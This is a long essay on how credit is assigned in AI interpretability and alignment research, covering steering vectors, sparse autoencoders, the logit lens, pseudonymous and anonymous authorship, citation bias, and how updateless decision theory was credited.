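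Turner also said that people working on activation steering cited the maze and GPT-2 papers too rarely, and he supplied BibTeX entries for both. He was complaining about the field in general and didn't accuse Anthropic of taking his idea. The only reply agreed with him.

Anthropic's research paper gives earlier work more credit than its announcement does. In a paragraph on activation steering in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trace the idea to vector arithmetic on image generators, mention *Representation Engineering*, and cite four works on steering language models, which appear to include the GPT-2 paper by Turner's team but not the maze paper. They also say that, unlike most earlier work, their method finds directions without anyone choosing a target behaviour in advance, and that they applied it to a much larger model.

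The first difference is substantial. Turner's team had to choose a contrast in advance, such as "Love" and "Hate". Templeton and colleagues tried a similar method on a few of their concepts, using the few examples they had used to identify each feature. This usually failed to change the model's behaviour as expected, even where their own method worked. They cautioned that the comparison was weak evidence about steering vectors built from more data. Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda reported mixed results in Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*. On GPT-2 XL, a feature for anger did better than an existing steering vector, but the results for a vector about weddings were less clear. So Golden Gate Claude was more than a larger version of Turner's experiment, though both depended on the discovery that adding a direction to a model's activations can predictably change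 what it writes.

Monte MacDiarmid, who co-wrote both the maze and GPT-2 papers, later co-wrote Anthropic's paper as well. He helped find its safety-relevant features and contributed examples of steering. Readers who credit "Anthropic" are therefore partly crediting someone from Turner's team without knowing it.

### The order of work on sparse autoencoders

Anthropic found the bridge feature with a sparse autoencoder, a method whose history is even more complicated. Individual neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A likely explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons.

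A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover these combinations. It approximates the first network's activations, x, as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₖdₖ.

Each d is a direction representing one feature, each f is that feature's strength, and b is a constant. Training reduces the approximation error and penalises the sum of the strengths, so only a few features are active at once. To make Golden Gate Claude, Anthropic set the strength of the bridge feature to a high value and ran the rest of the model as usual.

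This is a form of dictionary learning, a technique from the 1990s. Anthropic's 2022 paper *Toy Models of Superposition* had already suggested it as a way to undo superposition. In December 2022 Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of Conjecture, an AI company, followed this up in a forum post, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They built artificial activations out of known features so they could check whether the autoencoder found the right ones. They measured this by finding the most similar learned feature for each true feature and averaging the similarities. To their slight surprise, the autoencoder recovered the true features almost completely, even when it had up to eight times as many features as it needed. The results on a small real language model were different enough that they wanted more experiments before drawing conclusions.

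They described the post as preliminary and said they were publishing quickly so that others could build on it. The post explained the method in enough detail for others to repeat the work, which flag-planting posts usually don't do, but Conjecture kept the code private. A later post, *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, supplied public code and reported that Trenton Bricken at Anthropic had also replicated the result. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge presented further work from January and February 2023 in *Minor sparse coding update*.

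*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, a September 2023 preprint by a group that included Sharkey, applied the method to real language models. The features it found scored better than individual neurons on an automated test of interpretability. Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* a few weeks later.

| Date | Work | Main advance | Link to earlier work |
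|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Post by Sharkey, Braun and Millidge | Recovered known features from artificial data | Responded to Anthropic's research on superposition |
| September 2023 | Cunningham and colleagues | Found interpretable features in language models | Sharkey was a co-author |
| 4 October 2023 | Bricken and colleagues | Studied 4,096 features of a one-layer model in detail | Cited both outside works |
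| 21 May 2024 | Templeton and colleagues | Scaled the method to Claude 3 Sonnet | Credited Cunningham's and Bricken's papers together |

The autumn 2023 papers appeared close enough together to count as concurrent work. Bricken and colleagues still wrote that outsiders had "independently investigated" sparse autoencoders in response to Anthropic's 2022 paper, and called their own version similar to Sharkey's. The work was not entirely independent, because the two groups knew about each other's research. Sharkey and his co-authors had thanked Bricken for comments on their post, and Bricken had replicated its main result.

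This doesn't show that Anthropic took the idea from the post. Its researchers had tried several classic dictionary-learning methods before settling on the autoencoder. They said they chose it because it could handle very large datasets and because it was no more powerful than the model's own layers, so it was less likely to find features that the model itself couldn't use. Sharkey and his co-authors have priority for publishing the toy-data result, but neither they nor Anthropic can claim priority for the whole approach.

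Later authors still cite the forum post. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) cites it alongside Anthropic's two papers and the Cunningham preprint when introducing the method. Citation counts would be a poor way to divide credit among these works, partly because the outside paper is known by two names. The workshop version lists Hoagy Cunningham first, and the conference record, Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), lists Robert Huben first. Cunningham is also a co-author of Anthropic's 2024 paper, so its citations shouldn't all be counted as recognition for insiders.

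### Does a famous name change how people judge the same work?

The Anthropic cases can't show how readers would have reacted if an unknown group had published the same results. An experiment can come closer by changing only the author's name. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) did this in *Nobel and novice*, using a paper by the Nobel laureate Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua, a young researcher. According to *Pandora's Box*, Smith had about 54,000 citations at the time and Inoua had 42.

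The researchers submitted the paper to a finance journal and invited 3,300 people to review it. Each invitation named only Smith, only Inoua, or neither. Of those who saw Smith's name, 38.5% agreed to review, compared with 30.7% for the anonymous version and 28.5% for Inoua's. People who accept because they admire Smith may also judge his paper more kindly. The researchers therefore limited the second stage to reviewers who had accepted the anonymous invitation, and randomly assigned each of them one of the three versions.

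| Author shown | Agreed to review | Recommended rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Smith | 38.5% | 23% |
| None | 30.7% | 48% |
| Inoua | 28.5% | 65% |

The reviewers all saw the same paper, so its quality can't explain the difference in their recommendations. A reviewer could reasonably trust Smith more on a point that is hard to check, but it is difficult to justify a gap of 42 percentage points that way. The study used only one paper and a very famous economist, so the gap between Anthropic and an independent alignment researcher, for example, may be much smaller. The study also measured reviewers' judgments rather than who later got the credit.

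Anonymous review should reduce this bias at the large machine learning conferences. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* compared 71 computer science conferences, covering 21,535 articles. Newcomers to a conference wrote a smaller share of its papers when reviewers could see authors' names, even after the researchers adjusted for the conference's size, age and reputation. The study was observational, and conferences that show names may differ in other ways. But anonymous review can't do much about bias among readers, who usually know where a paper came from when they decide whether to open it.

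Promotion may influence that decision. In *Position*, Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024) studied more than 8,000 papers shared by two popular accounts on X, AK and Aran Komatsuzaki. They matched each paper with another from the same venue and year, on a similar topic and by similarly prominent authors. Papers shared by AK had a median of 24 citations, compared with 14 for the matched papers. For Komatsuzaki, the medians were 31 and 12.

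The two men might simply be good at choosing papers that would have done well anyway. To test this, the researchers looked at conference review scores, which AK and Komatsuzaki could hardly have influenced but which should reflect a paper's quality. They estimated the effect of sharing as

(Y₁ − N₁) − (Y₀ − N₀),

where Y is the proportion of papers with many citations and N is the proportion with high review scores. The subscript 1 means shared papers and 0 means the others. With invented numbers, suppose 60% of shared papers and 41% of the others are highly cited, a gap of 19 percentage points. If 54% of shared papers and 50% of the others have high scores, the method subtracts this gap of 4 points and attributes 15 to sharing.

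Weissburg and colleagues found an unadjusted gap of 19 points for papers in the top half by citations, 16 for the top quarter and 9 for the top tenth. The adjustment reduced these estimates, but all remained above zero. This is decent evidence that sharing helps, though not as good as a randomised trial. Review scores were available for only 939 of 7,222 pairs, and reviewers may not notice whatever makes a paper exciting on social media. They acknowledge that randomised trials in other fields found no significant effect of tweets on citations, though those trials may have little bearing on accounts with such large audiences of AI researchers.

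AK and Komatsuzaki mostly share new arXiv papers, often within a day of their release. An idea that exists only as a forum post therefore doesn't reach their followers, but a later paper that tests the idea may. The study didn't compare posts with papers, so it doesn't show how much credit shifts from posts to papers.

Language models might add to the imbalance when researchers ask them for references. In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2024) took 166 machine learning papers with 3,066 references, removed the references from the introductions, and asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 to suggest a work for each missing citation. About 64% of GPT-4's suggestions existed, and these had a median citation count 1,326 higher than the original references. The bias toward highly cited works remained after controlling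 for year, venue, title length and number of authors, and the other two models also showed it.

These models are old now, and they worked from memory without searching the web. A current assistant that searches LessWrong could easily find Sharkey's post. But searching may not remove the bias, because Google Scholar also tends to rank highly cited works first. The study covered references in conference papers, so it doesn't show how often a model would leave out a relevant forum post.

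A direct test for a Matthew effect in alignment would give researchers the same post or paper under the name of either a large laboratory or an unaffiliated author, then ask whether they would read, believe and cite it. Without such a test, it is reasonable to expect some effect, since the field has famous laboratories and far more papers than anyone can read. Nobody knows how large the effect is. Forum readers who know many of the independent researchers personally may be less impressed by a laboratory's name than economists were by Smith's.

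### What the laboratories added

Anthropic has a strong claim to much of the credit it received. When Bricken and colleagues published their work on a one-layer model, many researchers worried that sparse autoencoders would never work on a model large enough to matter. Templeton and colleagues later trained three sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. For any text, the autoencoders explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations with fewer than 300 active features. Some features responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, although the researchers had trained the autoencoders only on text.

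This took a lot of engineering. The team had to split the autoencoder across several chips, shuffle an enormous dataset of activations and build tools for browsing millions of features. It also ran many smaller experiments to work out how to divide its computing budget between more features and longer training. Even so, about 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. The team openly reported this and acknowledged that it was far from finding every feature. Someone who had only suggested trying the method on a large model would deserve little of the credit for this work.

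Claude 3 Sonnet is proprietary, so nobody outside Anthropic could have run the experiment, however good their ideas were. This doesn't make the result less valuable, and Strevens's argument for rewarding whoever delivers the benefit still applies. But the restricted access makes a successful demonstration on a frontier model weak evidence that the laboratory's researchers are better than the people whose work they used. This matters especially to grantmakers, who often try to predict what someone could do with more resources.

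On Merton's account, fame can help an idea even when it distorts the credit, because scientists are more likely to notice a contribution if somebody eminent introduces it. He cited evidence that a typical chemist read only about half of 1% of the articles in chemistry journals. Golden Gate Claude surely introduced activation steering to many people who would never have read a post about a mouse in a maze.

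Laboratories can get this benefit without leaving outsiders unknown. Anthropic's 2024 paper has a long statement of who did what, which separates having an idea from confirming it. It credits Bricken, for example, with proposing a change to the penalty on active features, and Templeton and Tom Conerly with verifying that the change helped. The public announcement could have credited earlier work on steering in one sentence with a link. Most people who played with Golden Gate Claude would have ignored it, but a reader who wanted to know where the idea came from would not have had to search the related-work section of a very long paper.

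## Credit under a pseudonym

Some outside researchers don't publish under their legal names. Anonymous and pseudonymous authors are in different positions, though readers often lump them together. An anonymous text carries no name, or one that anybody could use, so nobody can tell what else its author has written. A pseudonym is a stable name with one holder. SciBase's *The Basics*, a guide to a site where people review and discuss research, explains that anybody can post as "Anonymous" but each alias belongs to a single account.

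A writer can therefore build a reputation under a pseudonym. How much this helps depends on whether readers want to trace an idea, reward the person who had it, or hold someone accountable for mistakes.

| Author's name | Tracing the idea | Rewarding the person | Holding someone answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Only through the text's address and date | No | No |
| Stable pseudonym | Yes | Under that name | Partly |
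| Name used at work | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A pseudonymous author who misleads people can lose the karma and trust attached to the name, but can also abandon that name and start again under another.

### The logit lens

In 2020 the pseudonymous nostalgebraist posted *interpreting GPT* on LessWrong, introducing the logit lens. The largest version of GPT-2 has 48 layers, and between layers it represents each token as a list of 1,600 numbers, h. After the last layer, it multiplies this list by a matrix W with one row for each of the 50,257 tokens it knows. That gives every token a score, or logit, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens applies this final step early, after some layer ℓ:

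p_ℓ = softmax(W h_ℓ).

The result is roughly what the model would predict if it had to stop at that layer. When the text broke off at "We train GPT-3, an aut", one intermediate prediction was "oreceptor", which later layers corrected to "oregressive". Predictions typically went from nonsense to words of the right kind to something near the final answer, often well before the last layer.

nostalgebraist claimed only not to have seen the observation elsewhere, and credited two commenters by their usernames, algon33 and Gurkenglas, for suggesting a further comparison.

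Academic papers treat the pseudonym like a surname. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) cites "nostalgebraist, 2020" as the source of the technique it builds on, even though it reports that the technique is unreliable and gives no plausible predictions for models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo. One reason is that different layers may represent the same feature differently. In the 2020 post, nostalgebraist had explained that the technique would fail on a network that rotated its vectors at every layer, and added in May 2021 that a modified decoder helped dramatically with some models. That note, as well as the 2023 paper, is relevant to deciding who first improved the technique.

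The credit has lasted. Forum posts were still linking to nostalgebraist's post in 2026, including one in March about auditing models for hidden behaviours and one in July about how training methods affect interpretability. It probably helps that people still use the technique's original name, which isn't true of Mara's blind-spot drift. Readers can ask nostalgebraist questions through the forum without knowing a legal name.

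### "Simulators" and the role-play paper

Writers on advanced AI used to sort it into oracles that answer questions, genies that carry out orders and agents that pursue a goal without further instructions. In *Simulators* (2022), janus argued that training had instead made GPT a simulator, which continues a text according to patterns it has learned, and called the characters in the text "simulacra". Just as the same physical laws govern people with different aims and rocks with none, janus argued, a simulator can produce a character with goals without sharing them. janus limited the claim to a GPT that is inner-aligned.

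In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds used the same distinction to describe chatbots without treating them as human. The preprint appeared in May 2023, and *Nature* published the reviewed version that November. In the preprint, they compared a chatbot to someone playing twenty questions without ever choosing an object. A chatbot playing the game gives answers that fit its earlier ones, and if the user regenerates the final answer, it may name a different object that also fits. They argued that a chatbot similarly keeps a range of possible characters open, which narrows as the conversation goes on, rather than committing to one.

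They also suggested how to distinguish different kinds of falsehood. If a chatbot is making something up, its answers will vary widely when a user regenerates them. If it has learned something false or outdated, it will give much the same answer each time. A chatbot playing a deceptive character may also be consistent, but asking the same question in different contexts can expose it. Many of their examples come from ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing chatbot, neither of which was public when janus wrote, so the paper extends the idea.

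The preprint cites "Janus, 2022" twice, once for the idea of a chatbot as many simulacra in superposition and once for the idea of the language model as a simulator. Its reference list gives the pseudonym, the title, the forum, the exact date and a link. By comparison, *Mind the Gap!* left Richard Ngo's name out of its reference to his post.

Shanahan goes further in *Large Language Models*, on his website, where he writes that the role-play angle "draws heavily on" janus's post. Someone who reads only the preprint could take the two citations as credit for a couple of metaphors rather than for much of the approach. The sentence from his website would have been useful in the paper, where far more people will look for the idea's origin.

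*Role-Play Zero-Shot Prompting with Large Language Models for Open-Domain Human-Machine Conversation* (2024) credits the "simulacra and simulator framing" to Shanahan and colleagues. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) also cites their *Nature* paper. To trace the framing from the 2024 paper to janus, readers have to go through Shanahan and colleagues' references.

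The pseudonym may have little to do with this. Matthew Barnett published his post about keys and chests under an ordinary name, and people also stopped citing it once there were papers to cite instead. A short paper in *Nature* is easier to cite than a long forum post, whoever wrote the post. For the logit lens, the 2023 paper gave its improved technique a new name, so researchers who use the original still have a reason to cite nostalgebraist.

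### A proof by "Anonymous 4chan Poster"

An anonymous author has no account to which later work can add a reputation. In September 2011 someone on 4chan, a message board where people can post without a name, asked how to watch the 14 episodes of an anime season in every possible order with as little viewing as possible. For three episodes, the sequence 123121321 contains all six orders. In less than an hour, as Quanta Magazine's *Mystery Math Whiz and Novelist Advance Permutation Problem* (2018) recounts, an anonymous person replied with a proof that 14 episodes would take at least 93,884,313,611 viewings. For n episodes, the proof gives a lower bound, a number that the true minimum can't fall below, of

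n! + (n − 1)! + (n − 2)! + n − 3,

where n! means the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n.

The proof counts the episodes a viewer must add to get from one order to the next. Adding one episode can only rotate the order, as from 123 to 231. Reaching an order outside that set of rotations takes at least two. Each time the viewer finishes an order, the number of episodes added since the first order is at least p + c + v − 2, where p is the number of different orders seen, c is the number of sets of rotations completed before that order, and v is the number of larger groups of orders entered. Once the viewer has seen every order, p is n!, c is at least (n − 1)! − 1, and v is at least (n − 2)!. Adding the n episodes of the first order gives the formula.

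The anonymous proof could be checked without knowing who wrote it, but for seven years hardly anyone tried. The mathematician Nathaniel Johnston found a copy through Google within days and thought it plausible, but didn't check it carefully. The missing name may not have been the main reason the proof was neglected. Mathematicians thought they already knew the exact formula, so a lower bound seemed uninteresting. Robin Houston disproved that formula in 2014, and interest in the lower bound returned in 2018 when the novelist Greg Egan proved an upper bound close to it. Houston and Jay Pantone then independently verified the anonymous proof, which Pantone found hard because its author hadn't expressed the main ideas clearly.

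Vatter (2018) told an online group about a new paper which stated that nobody had improved an older lower bound. Houston replied that somebody had, but he called the proof "hard to cite" because it was on a wiki page credited to "Anonymous". Three days later, Vatter, Houston and Pantone wrote it up as *A lower bound on the length of the shortest superpattern* (2018), with "Anonymous 4chan Poster" as first author. The paper links to the wiki page and an archived copy of the 4chan discussion. In November, Anonymous 4chan Poster, Albert and colleagues added a result about Egan's construction, with the poster still listed first. Silver's book chapter about the proof, *Superanonymous* (2026), also credits it to the poster under the same description.

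This solution is generous and makes the idea easy to trace. It helps the poster much less, because anybody could claim to be "Anonymous 4chan Poster", and the real one would need private evidence to prove it. janus and nostalgebraist could prove who they were much more easily, by posting an agreed phrase from their accounts. The solution also stretches the meaning of authorship, since the poster apparently neither approved the write-up nor took responsibility for it. The mathematicians who signed it therefore had to vouch for the whole proof.

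### Which names arXiv and the conferences accept

The mathematicians would have trouble putting that byline on arXiv today. Its help page *Title and Abstract Fields* bans anonymous submissions, requires "complete, and accurate author information" and makes the submitter responsible for getting every author's consent. *Policies for Format Requirements* also bans anonymity. A collaboration may list itself under its group name alone, but the paper itself must name every member.

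None of these rules mentions pseudonyms. However, *Identity and Affiliation* warns that misrepresenting one's identity can lead to immediate and permanent suspension, so nostalgebraist would be unwise to upload a paper under that name without asking first.

arXiv has a practical reason for being strict. It holds authors fully responsible for a paper's contents, as The Next Web reported, whatever tools they used to produce it. Its one-year ban for unchecked AI output would mean little if people could return the next day under a new name, and for the same reason each person may have only one account.

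The main machine learning conferences take submissions and manage reviews through the website OpenReview. *Signing up for OpenReview* tells users to enter their full name as they want it to appear in publications. This leaves some room for a professional name but doesn't encourage using a forum handle. According to *Add or remove a name from your profile*, users can also keep several names and choose one to display.

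Hiding names during review is different from publishing under a pseudonym, because the organisers can see the names and readers see them if the paper is accepted. Reviewers may also learn who the authors are, since many conferences let authors post a named preprint. ACL Rolling Review, which manages reviewing for the main conferences on language processing, allows this at any time.

A few publishers accept pseudonyms. Anoma, which runs a series of technical reports, asks authors who wish to remain anonymous for their most relevant pseudonym. AfricArXiv, a preprint repository for African research, has a *Policy on Pseudonymous Submissions for Scholars at Risk* that allows pseudonyms only for authors who show a credible risk to their safety and give the moderators their legal names in confidence. The moderators can then check for conflicts of interest, and the public record may note that they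 have verified the author's identity. The moderators reject requests made for convenience or branding.

### Should alignment researchers use pseudonyms?

One argument for pseudonyms is that they let readers judge the work itself, but hiding the name during review and revealing it later does this better. Reviewers in the finance experiment were much harsher on the same paper when it carried an unknown author's name instead of Vernon Smith's. A new pseudonym protects an author from being compared with Smith, but it also looks like an unknown author's name, and busy readers may skip the post. With a well-known pseudonym, readers don't judge the argument alone either, because people who open janus's next post already expect something interesting.

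Safety is a stronger reason. Privacy Guides' *Real-Name Policies* (2025) points out that stalkers often know their victim's legal name and can easily find any account that uses it, even if the victim has blocked them. AfricArXiv's confidential check addresses the worry that nobody would be accountable, but the author has to trust whoever keeps the list, and AfricArXiv says it can't guarantee complete anonymity. In 2025, a bug in OpenReview undermined the anonymity of authors and reviewers, as Atoms described.

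A pseudonym also separates a researcher's opinions from their employer. Someone at a laboratory may want to discuss a half-formed idea without readers taking it for company policy, or to criticise the company's safety plans without hurting their chances of promotion. This seems a good reason to publish opinions under another name, but a pseudonym doesn't release anyone from a duty of confidentiality. It also hides where the writer works, which readers might want to know.

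A pseudonymous author might praise a laboratory's method without revealing that they work there. Conference organisers might catch this. ACL Rolling Review's *Declaring A Conflict Of Interest* counts a shared employer as a conflict, as well as recent collaboration or supervision, and describes automatic checks that compare people's OpenReview profiles. A forum has no comparable check on pseudonymous authors. They can disclose an interest without giving a name, for example by writing "I work for a company that sells this", but readers can't verify that they have disclosed everything.

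How much an undeclared employer matters depends on the kind of post. The logit lens came with code that anyone could run, so readers had little need to know nostalgebraist's employer to judge whether it worked. A pseudonymous report of what models did in private tests requires much more trust, and an undeclared employer could change how a sensible reader weighs the whole report.

Credit under a pseudonym is also hard to use on a CV. The writer can privately tell a grantmaker or employer about the pseudonym and use the account to prove it's theirs, but each disclosure makes it more likely that their real name will leak. Disclosure also doesn't help with employers who are looking for people to hire but haven't heard from the writer, because the writer may have no reputation under their real name.

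Revealing a real name later solves only part of this problem. arXiv can change an author's name on existing papers and in its listings, but it can't change references in other people's work. OpenReview can update its records but doesn't change the PDFs. Papers that cited "nostalgebraist, 2020" will keep that citation whatever name the author uses next.

In 2026 a participant in a LessWrong discussion of citation tools suggested telling authors that they are more likely to be cited if they use their real name as their username. The comment gave no figures, but the claim is plausible. The logit lens and "Simulators" are poor counterexamples because both posts were unusually successful, and some academics may feel awkward about putting a username in a reference list. Software can handle usernames, and the tags that got Gwern Branwen's essays into Google Scholar would work with any name. But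 authors who use their real names may also be more likely to have academic jobs, published papers and friends who write papers. If awkward-looking usernames are the problem, a pseudonym with a first and last name would fix it, but changing a username would make little difference if people mostly cite authors they know.

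## Ideas from private documents, comments and conversations

Alignment researchers comment on each other's drafts and talk at workshops, and an idea from these exchanges may reach the public in another author's post or paper. Publishing under a real name doesn't help people whose ideas appear only in someone else's work.

Public comments are the easiest of these sources to credit. Each LessWrong comment has its own address, date and username, so authors can cite it much like a post, although it has no title and its writer may edit it later. A margin comment in a shared document is also dated, but outsiders can't open the document and its owner can delete it. A conversation leaves only people's memories of it, which can differ even when everyone is honest, and someone may mistake an idea they heard a year ago for their own. In the 2024 dispute over refusal, Hendrycks relied partly on his account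 of private talks between the two teams, which readers couldn't check.

### Forms of credit

Authors can credit a private source in several ways, listed here from strongest to weakest.

| Form | What a reader learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Co-authorship | The person helped produce the work and answers for it | Doesn't show who had the idea |
| Citation | Where and when the idea appeared | Needs a text to cite |
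| "Personal communication" | Who said it, and usually when | Nobody else can check it |
| Named acknowledgement | Who helped, and sometimes how | Citation counts ignore it |
| General thanks | Somebody helped | No individual gets credit |

This order reflects how much each form usually helps a person's reputation. A citation is better than co-authorship for establishing priority because it points to an earlier, dated text.

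In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), a paper on how rational agents should choose, Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that the philosopher James Joyce considers it rational for an agent's decision-making to be inconsistent over time, a view they reject. They gave "a 2015 personal conversation" as their source, so readers can't find out how Joyce put it or what qualifications he added. Authors who cite a conversation should show the other person the sentence before publishing it, especially if they plan to argue against the view.

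Acknowledgements vary a lot in how much they explain. In a survey of research topics, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) thanked Luke Muehlhauser for a list of possible strategic projects and Nate Soares and colleagues for their technical agenda, which lets readers trace those parts of the survey. The forum post *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* begins by thanking three people for "valuable comments on a draft" but doesn't specify what any of them contributed.

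### Should one comment make someone an author?

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) publishes widely used rules on authorship. Machine learning conferences don't have to follow them, but they are useful for thinking about cases like Tomas's. Under ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, an author must:

1. contribute substantially to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data;
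2. draft the work or review it critically for important intellectual content;
3. approve the final version; and
4. agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work.

Tomas suggested the two-overseer experiment in one margin comment on Mara's document. That is a contribution to the design, so he meets the first ICMJE criterion. He meets none of the others, since he didn't write, review or approve her post. But ICMJE says that anyone who meets the first criterion should get the chance to review, help draft and approve the manuscript, so Mara can't exclude him as an author because he did none of these. She should have sent him her draft and offered to make him a co-author.

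If he had declined, she should have thanked him specifically for proposing the experiment. ICMJE advises journals to require written permission from everyone an author thanks, because readers may think those people endorse the conclusions.

The university group doesn't owe Tomas authorship. It found the experiment in a public post, and if using a published idea made its originator an author, papers would have to list many of the people they cite. The group should cite Mara's post and mention Tomas if it knows that the experiment was his. But Mara only thanked him in her last line, without making clear what he contributed, so the group has no way to know, and he could go uncredited in every later paper.

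ICMJE doesn't define "substantially", and people may disagree about whether a comment supplied the main idea or repeated something the author had already planned. ICMJE leaves such disputes to the institution where the work took place, but Mara has no institution, so she and Tomas would have to settle any disagreement themselves. A commenter has been offered co-authorship before, for the paper on Goodhart's law that grew out of a forum post.

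The Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT) has 14 roles for describing what each person did, rather than rules for who counts as an author: conceptualization, data curation, formal analysis, funding acquisition, investigation, methodology, project administration, resources, software, supervision, validation, visualization, writing the original draft, and reviewing and editing. Tomas would get "methodology" for the experiment and perhaps "conceptualization", which covers ideas and research aims. Mara would get "conceptualization" and "writing the original draft". Journals usually assign these roles only to listed authors, so the system wouldn't help Tomas unless he was already an author. Forum writers could use the same labels in their acknowledgements for anyone they wanted to credit.

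A forum or blog byline can be especially hard to interpret. Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explained in a footnote to MIRI's *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018) that his name on the post meant he endorsed it. He had written a decent part of it and supplied many of the ideas, but other staff wrote some of the text and helped develop the ideas. Several of them could probably have qualified as authors under ICMJE's criteria.

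### From Wei Dai's post to functional decision theory

The history of updateless decision theory includes an unpublished theory, forum discussions, posts and papers. Readers can trace it because enough people publicly named their sources.

Decision theory studies how a rational agent should choose. In 2009 LessWrong users were discussing problems in which somebody can predict the agent's choice. Vladimir Nesov introduced "counterfactual mugging" that March, according to *Timeline of decision theory*. In this problem, a predictor tosses a coin. On heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. On tails, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. An agent that has already seen heads seems to gain nothing by paying, yet agents who are willing to pay do better on average.

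Yudkowsky had an unpublished theory about such problems, called timeless decision theory. In August 2009, Wei Dai (2009) wrote in *Towards a New Decision Theory* that there seemed to be little hope of Yudkowsky publishing it soon, so Dai would combine ideas from the forum with "a few of my own". A commenter complained that people kept referring to Yudkowsky's theory as if it were real, and asked how anyone was supposed to make sense of this before he published it. Six days after Dai's post, Yudkowsky posted *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, and a full-length document followed in 2010.

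Dai treated the agent as an algorithm that receives an input, containing everything it remembers and observes, and returns an output. The algorithm considers what would happen in all the worlds it cares about if it returned a particular output for that input. It doesn't first rule out worlds in which the coin landed the other way. In Dai's version of the mugging, the agent starts with $100. If the predictor is perfect, an agent that pays after heads has nothing left in that case and $10,100 after tails, so its expected balance is

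0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $10,100 = $5,050.

An agent that refuses has $100 either way.

In February 2010 Dai posted a correction to his algorithm. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) describes the revised version as comparing complete mappings from inputs to outputs, choosing the best one, and only then looking up the output for the input it received. Suppose one copy of a program receives the number 1 and another receives 2, and they win only if one answers A and the other answers B. They are certain to win if both choose the mapping "A for 1, B for 2", but they may not coordinate if each considers only its own input.

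*Another attempt to explain UDT*, a forum post from November 2010, presents the theory as "Wei Dai's idea", and LessWrong's wiki page *Updateless Decision Theory* names him as its inventor.

Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, also credited Dai with the theory but traced its two main ideas further back. One is policy selection, which means choosing a whole mapping from observations to actions before taking the actual observation into account. They named the philosopher David Gauthier and a 2004 paper by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne as forerunners of this idea. The other is that agents should consider what would happen if their algorithm gave a different output everywhere it runs, including in a predictor's model of them. They wrote that Yudkowsky and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn discovered this second idea independently.

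Two years later, Yudkowsky and Soares gave Dai much less specific credit. They called functional decision theory "entirely new" and listed him among six people who had explored ideas "reminiscent" of it. But their main rule closely resembles Dai's original one. Both rules take the observation as an input and consider what would happen if the agent's decision function gave a different output for it, without first updating on the observation. In two footnotes, Yudkowsky and Soares said they preferred a version that chooses whole policies. Dai had made this change in February 2010, but they cited nobody for it there, and his 2009 post is his only work in their reference list. The May 2018 version of their paper has no acknowledgements section, so readers can't tell who helped through comments or conversation.

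Yudkowsky and Soares did add a good deal. They expressed their rule using graphs of what depends on what, which makes it easy to compare with the standard causal theory, and worked through nine dilemmas. They claimed a single simple rule as their contribution and listed Yudkowsky's own earlier theory alongside Dai's, so they don't seem to have been trying to keep the credit for themselves. Still, "reminiscent" is too weak a word for this much overlap. Soares had already helped write a much clearer account of what came from Dai, and including a paragraph of it would have been enough.

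Later authors can also miscredit ideas by accident. The technical report *Anthropic decision theory* attributes functional decision theory to "Soares and Fallenstein, 2017", which leaves out Yudkowsky and credits Fallenstein, who didn't co-write the 2017 paper.

### Christopher Meacham's similar proposal

Christopher Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* appeared in *Philosophical Studies* in 2010 and proposed a decision procedure that Soares and Fallenstein described as similar to Dai's. "Binding" means committing oneself in advance to a course of action. An agent that selects policies gets much the same benefit without binding itself, because it acts as it would have committed itself to act.

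Dai's post has the earlier date unless Meacham had already made a draft public. But journals often take months to review and publish a paper, so Meacham may have finished his before Dai posted. This makes it likely that the two men worked independently, but doesn't prove it. Soares and Fallenstein called Yudkowsky's and Spohn's discoveries independent, but said only that Meacham's procedure was similar to Dai's. A dated draft or a public statement from either man would be better evidence. Philosophers may be more likely to find Meacham's paper because it appeared in a philosophy journal, but that doesn't affect who was first.

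### MIRI's undisclosed research

Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, recalled that the organisation had worried about whether Yudkowsky's theory was dangerous before releasing it. MIRI later held back other work as well. In November 2018 it announced that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that most results would stay inside the organisation unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) confirmed that the policy covered its research overall.

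One reason Soares gave was that an insight about alignment might help people build more powerful AI, and he thought it was very hard to predict which insights would. Researchers who worried about this avoided whole areas of thought and reported thinking more freely in closed rooms and at retreats. He also thought that explaining half-formed ideas took a lot of time and helped few outsiders. He compared such ideas to Michael Faraday's laboratory notes on electromagnetism, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell turned them into equations.

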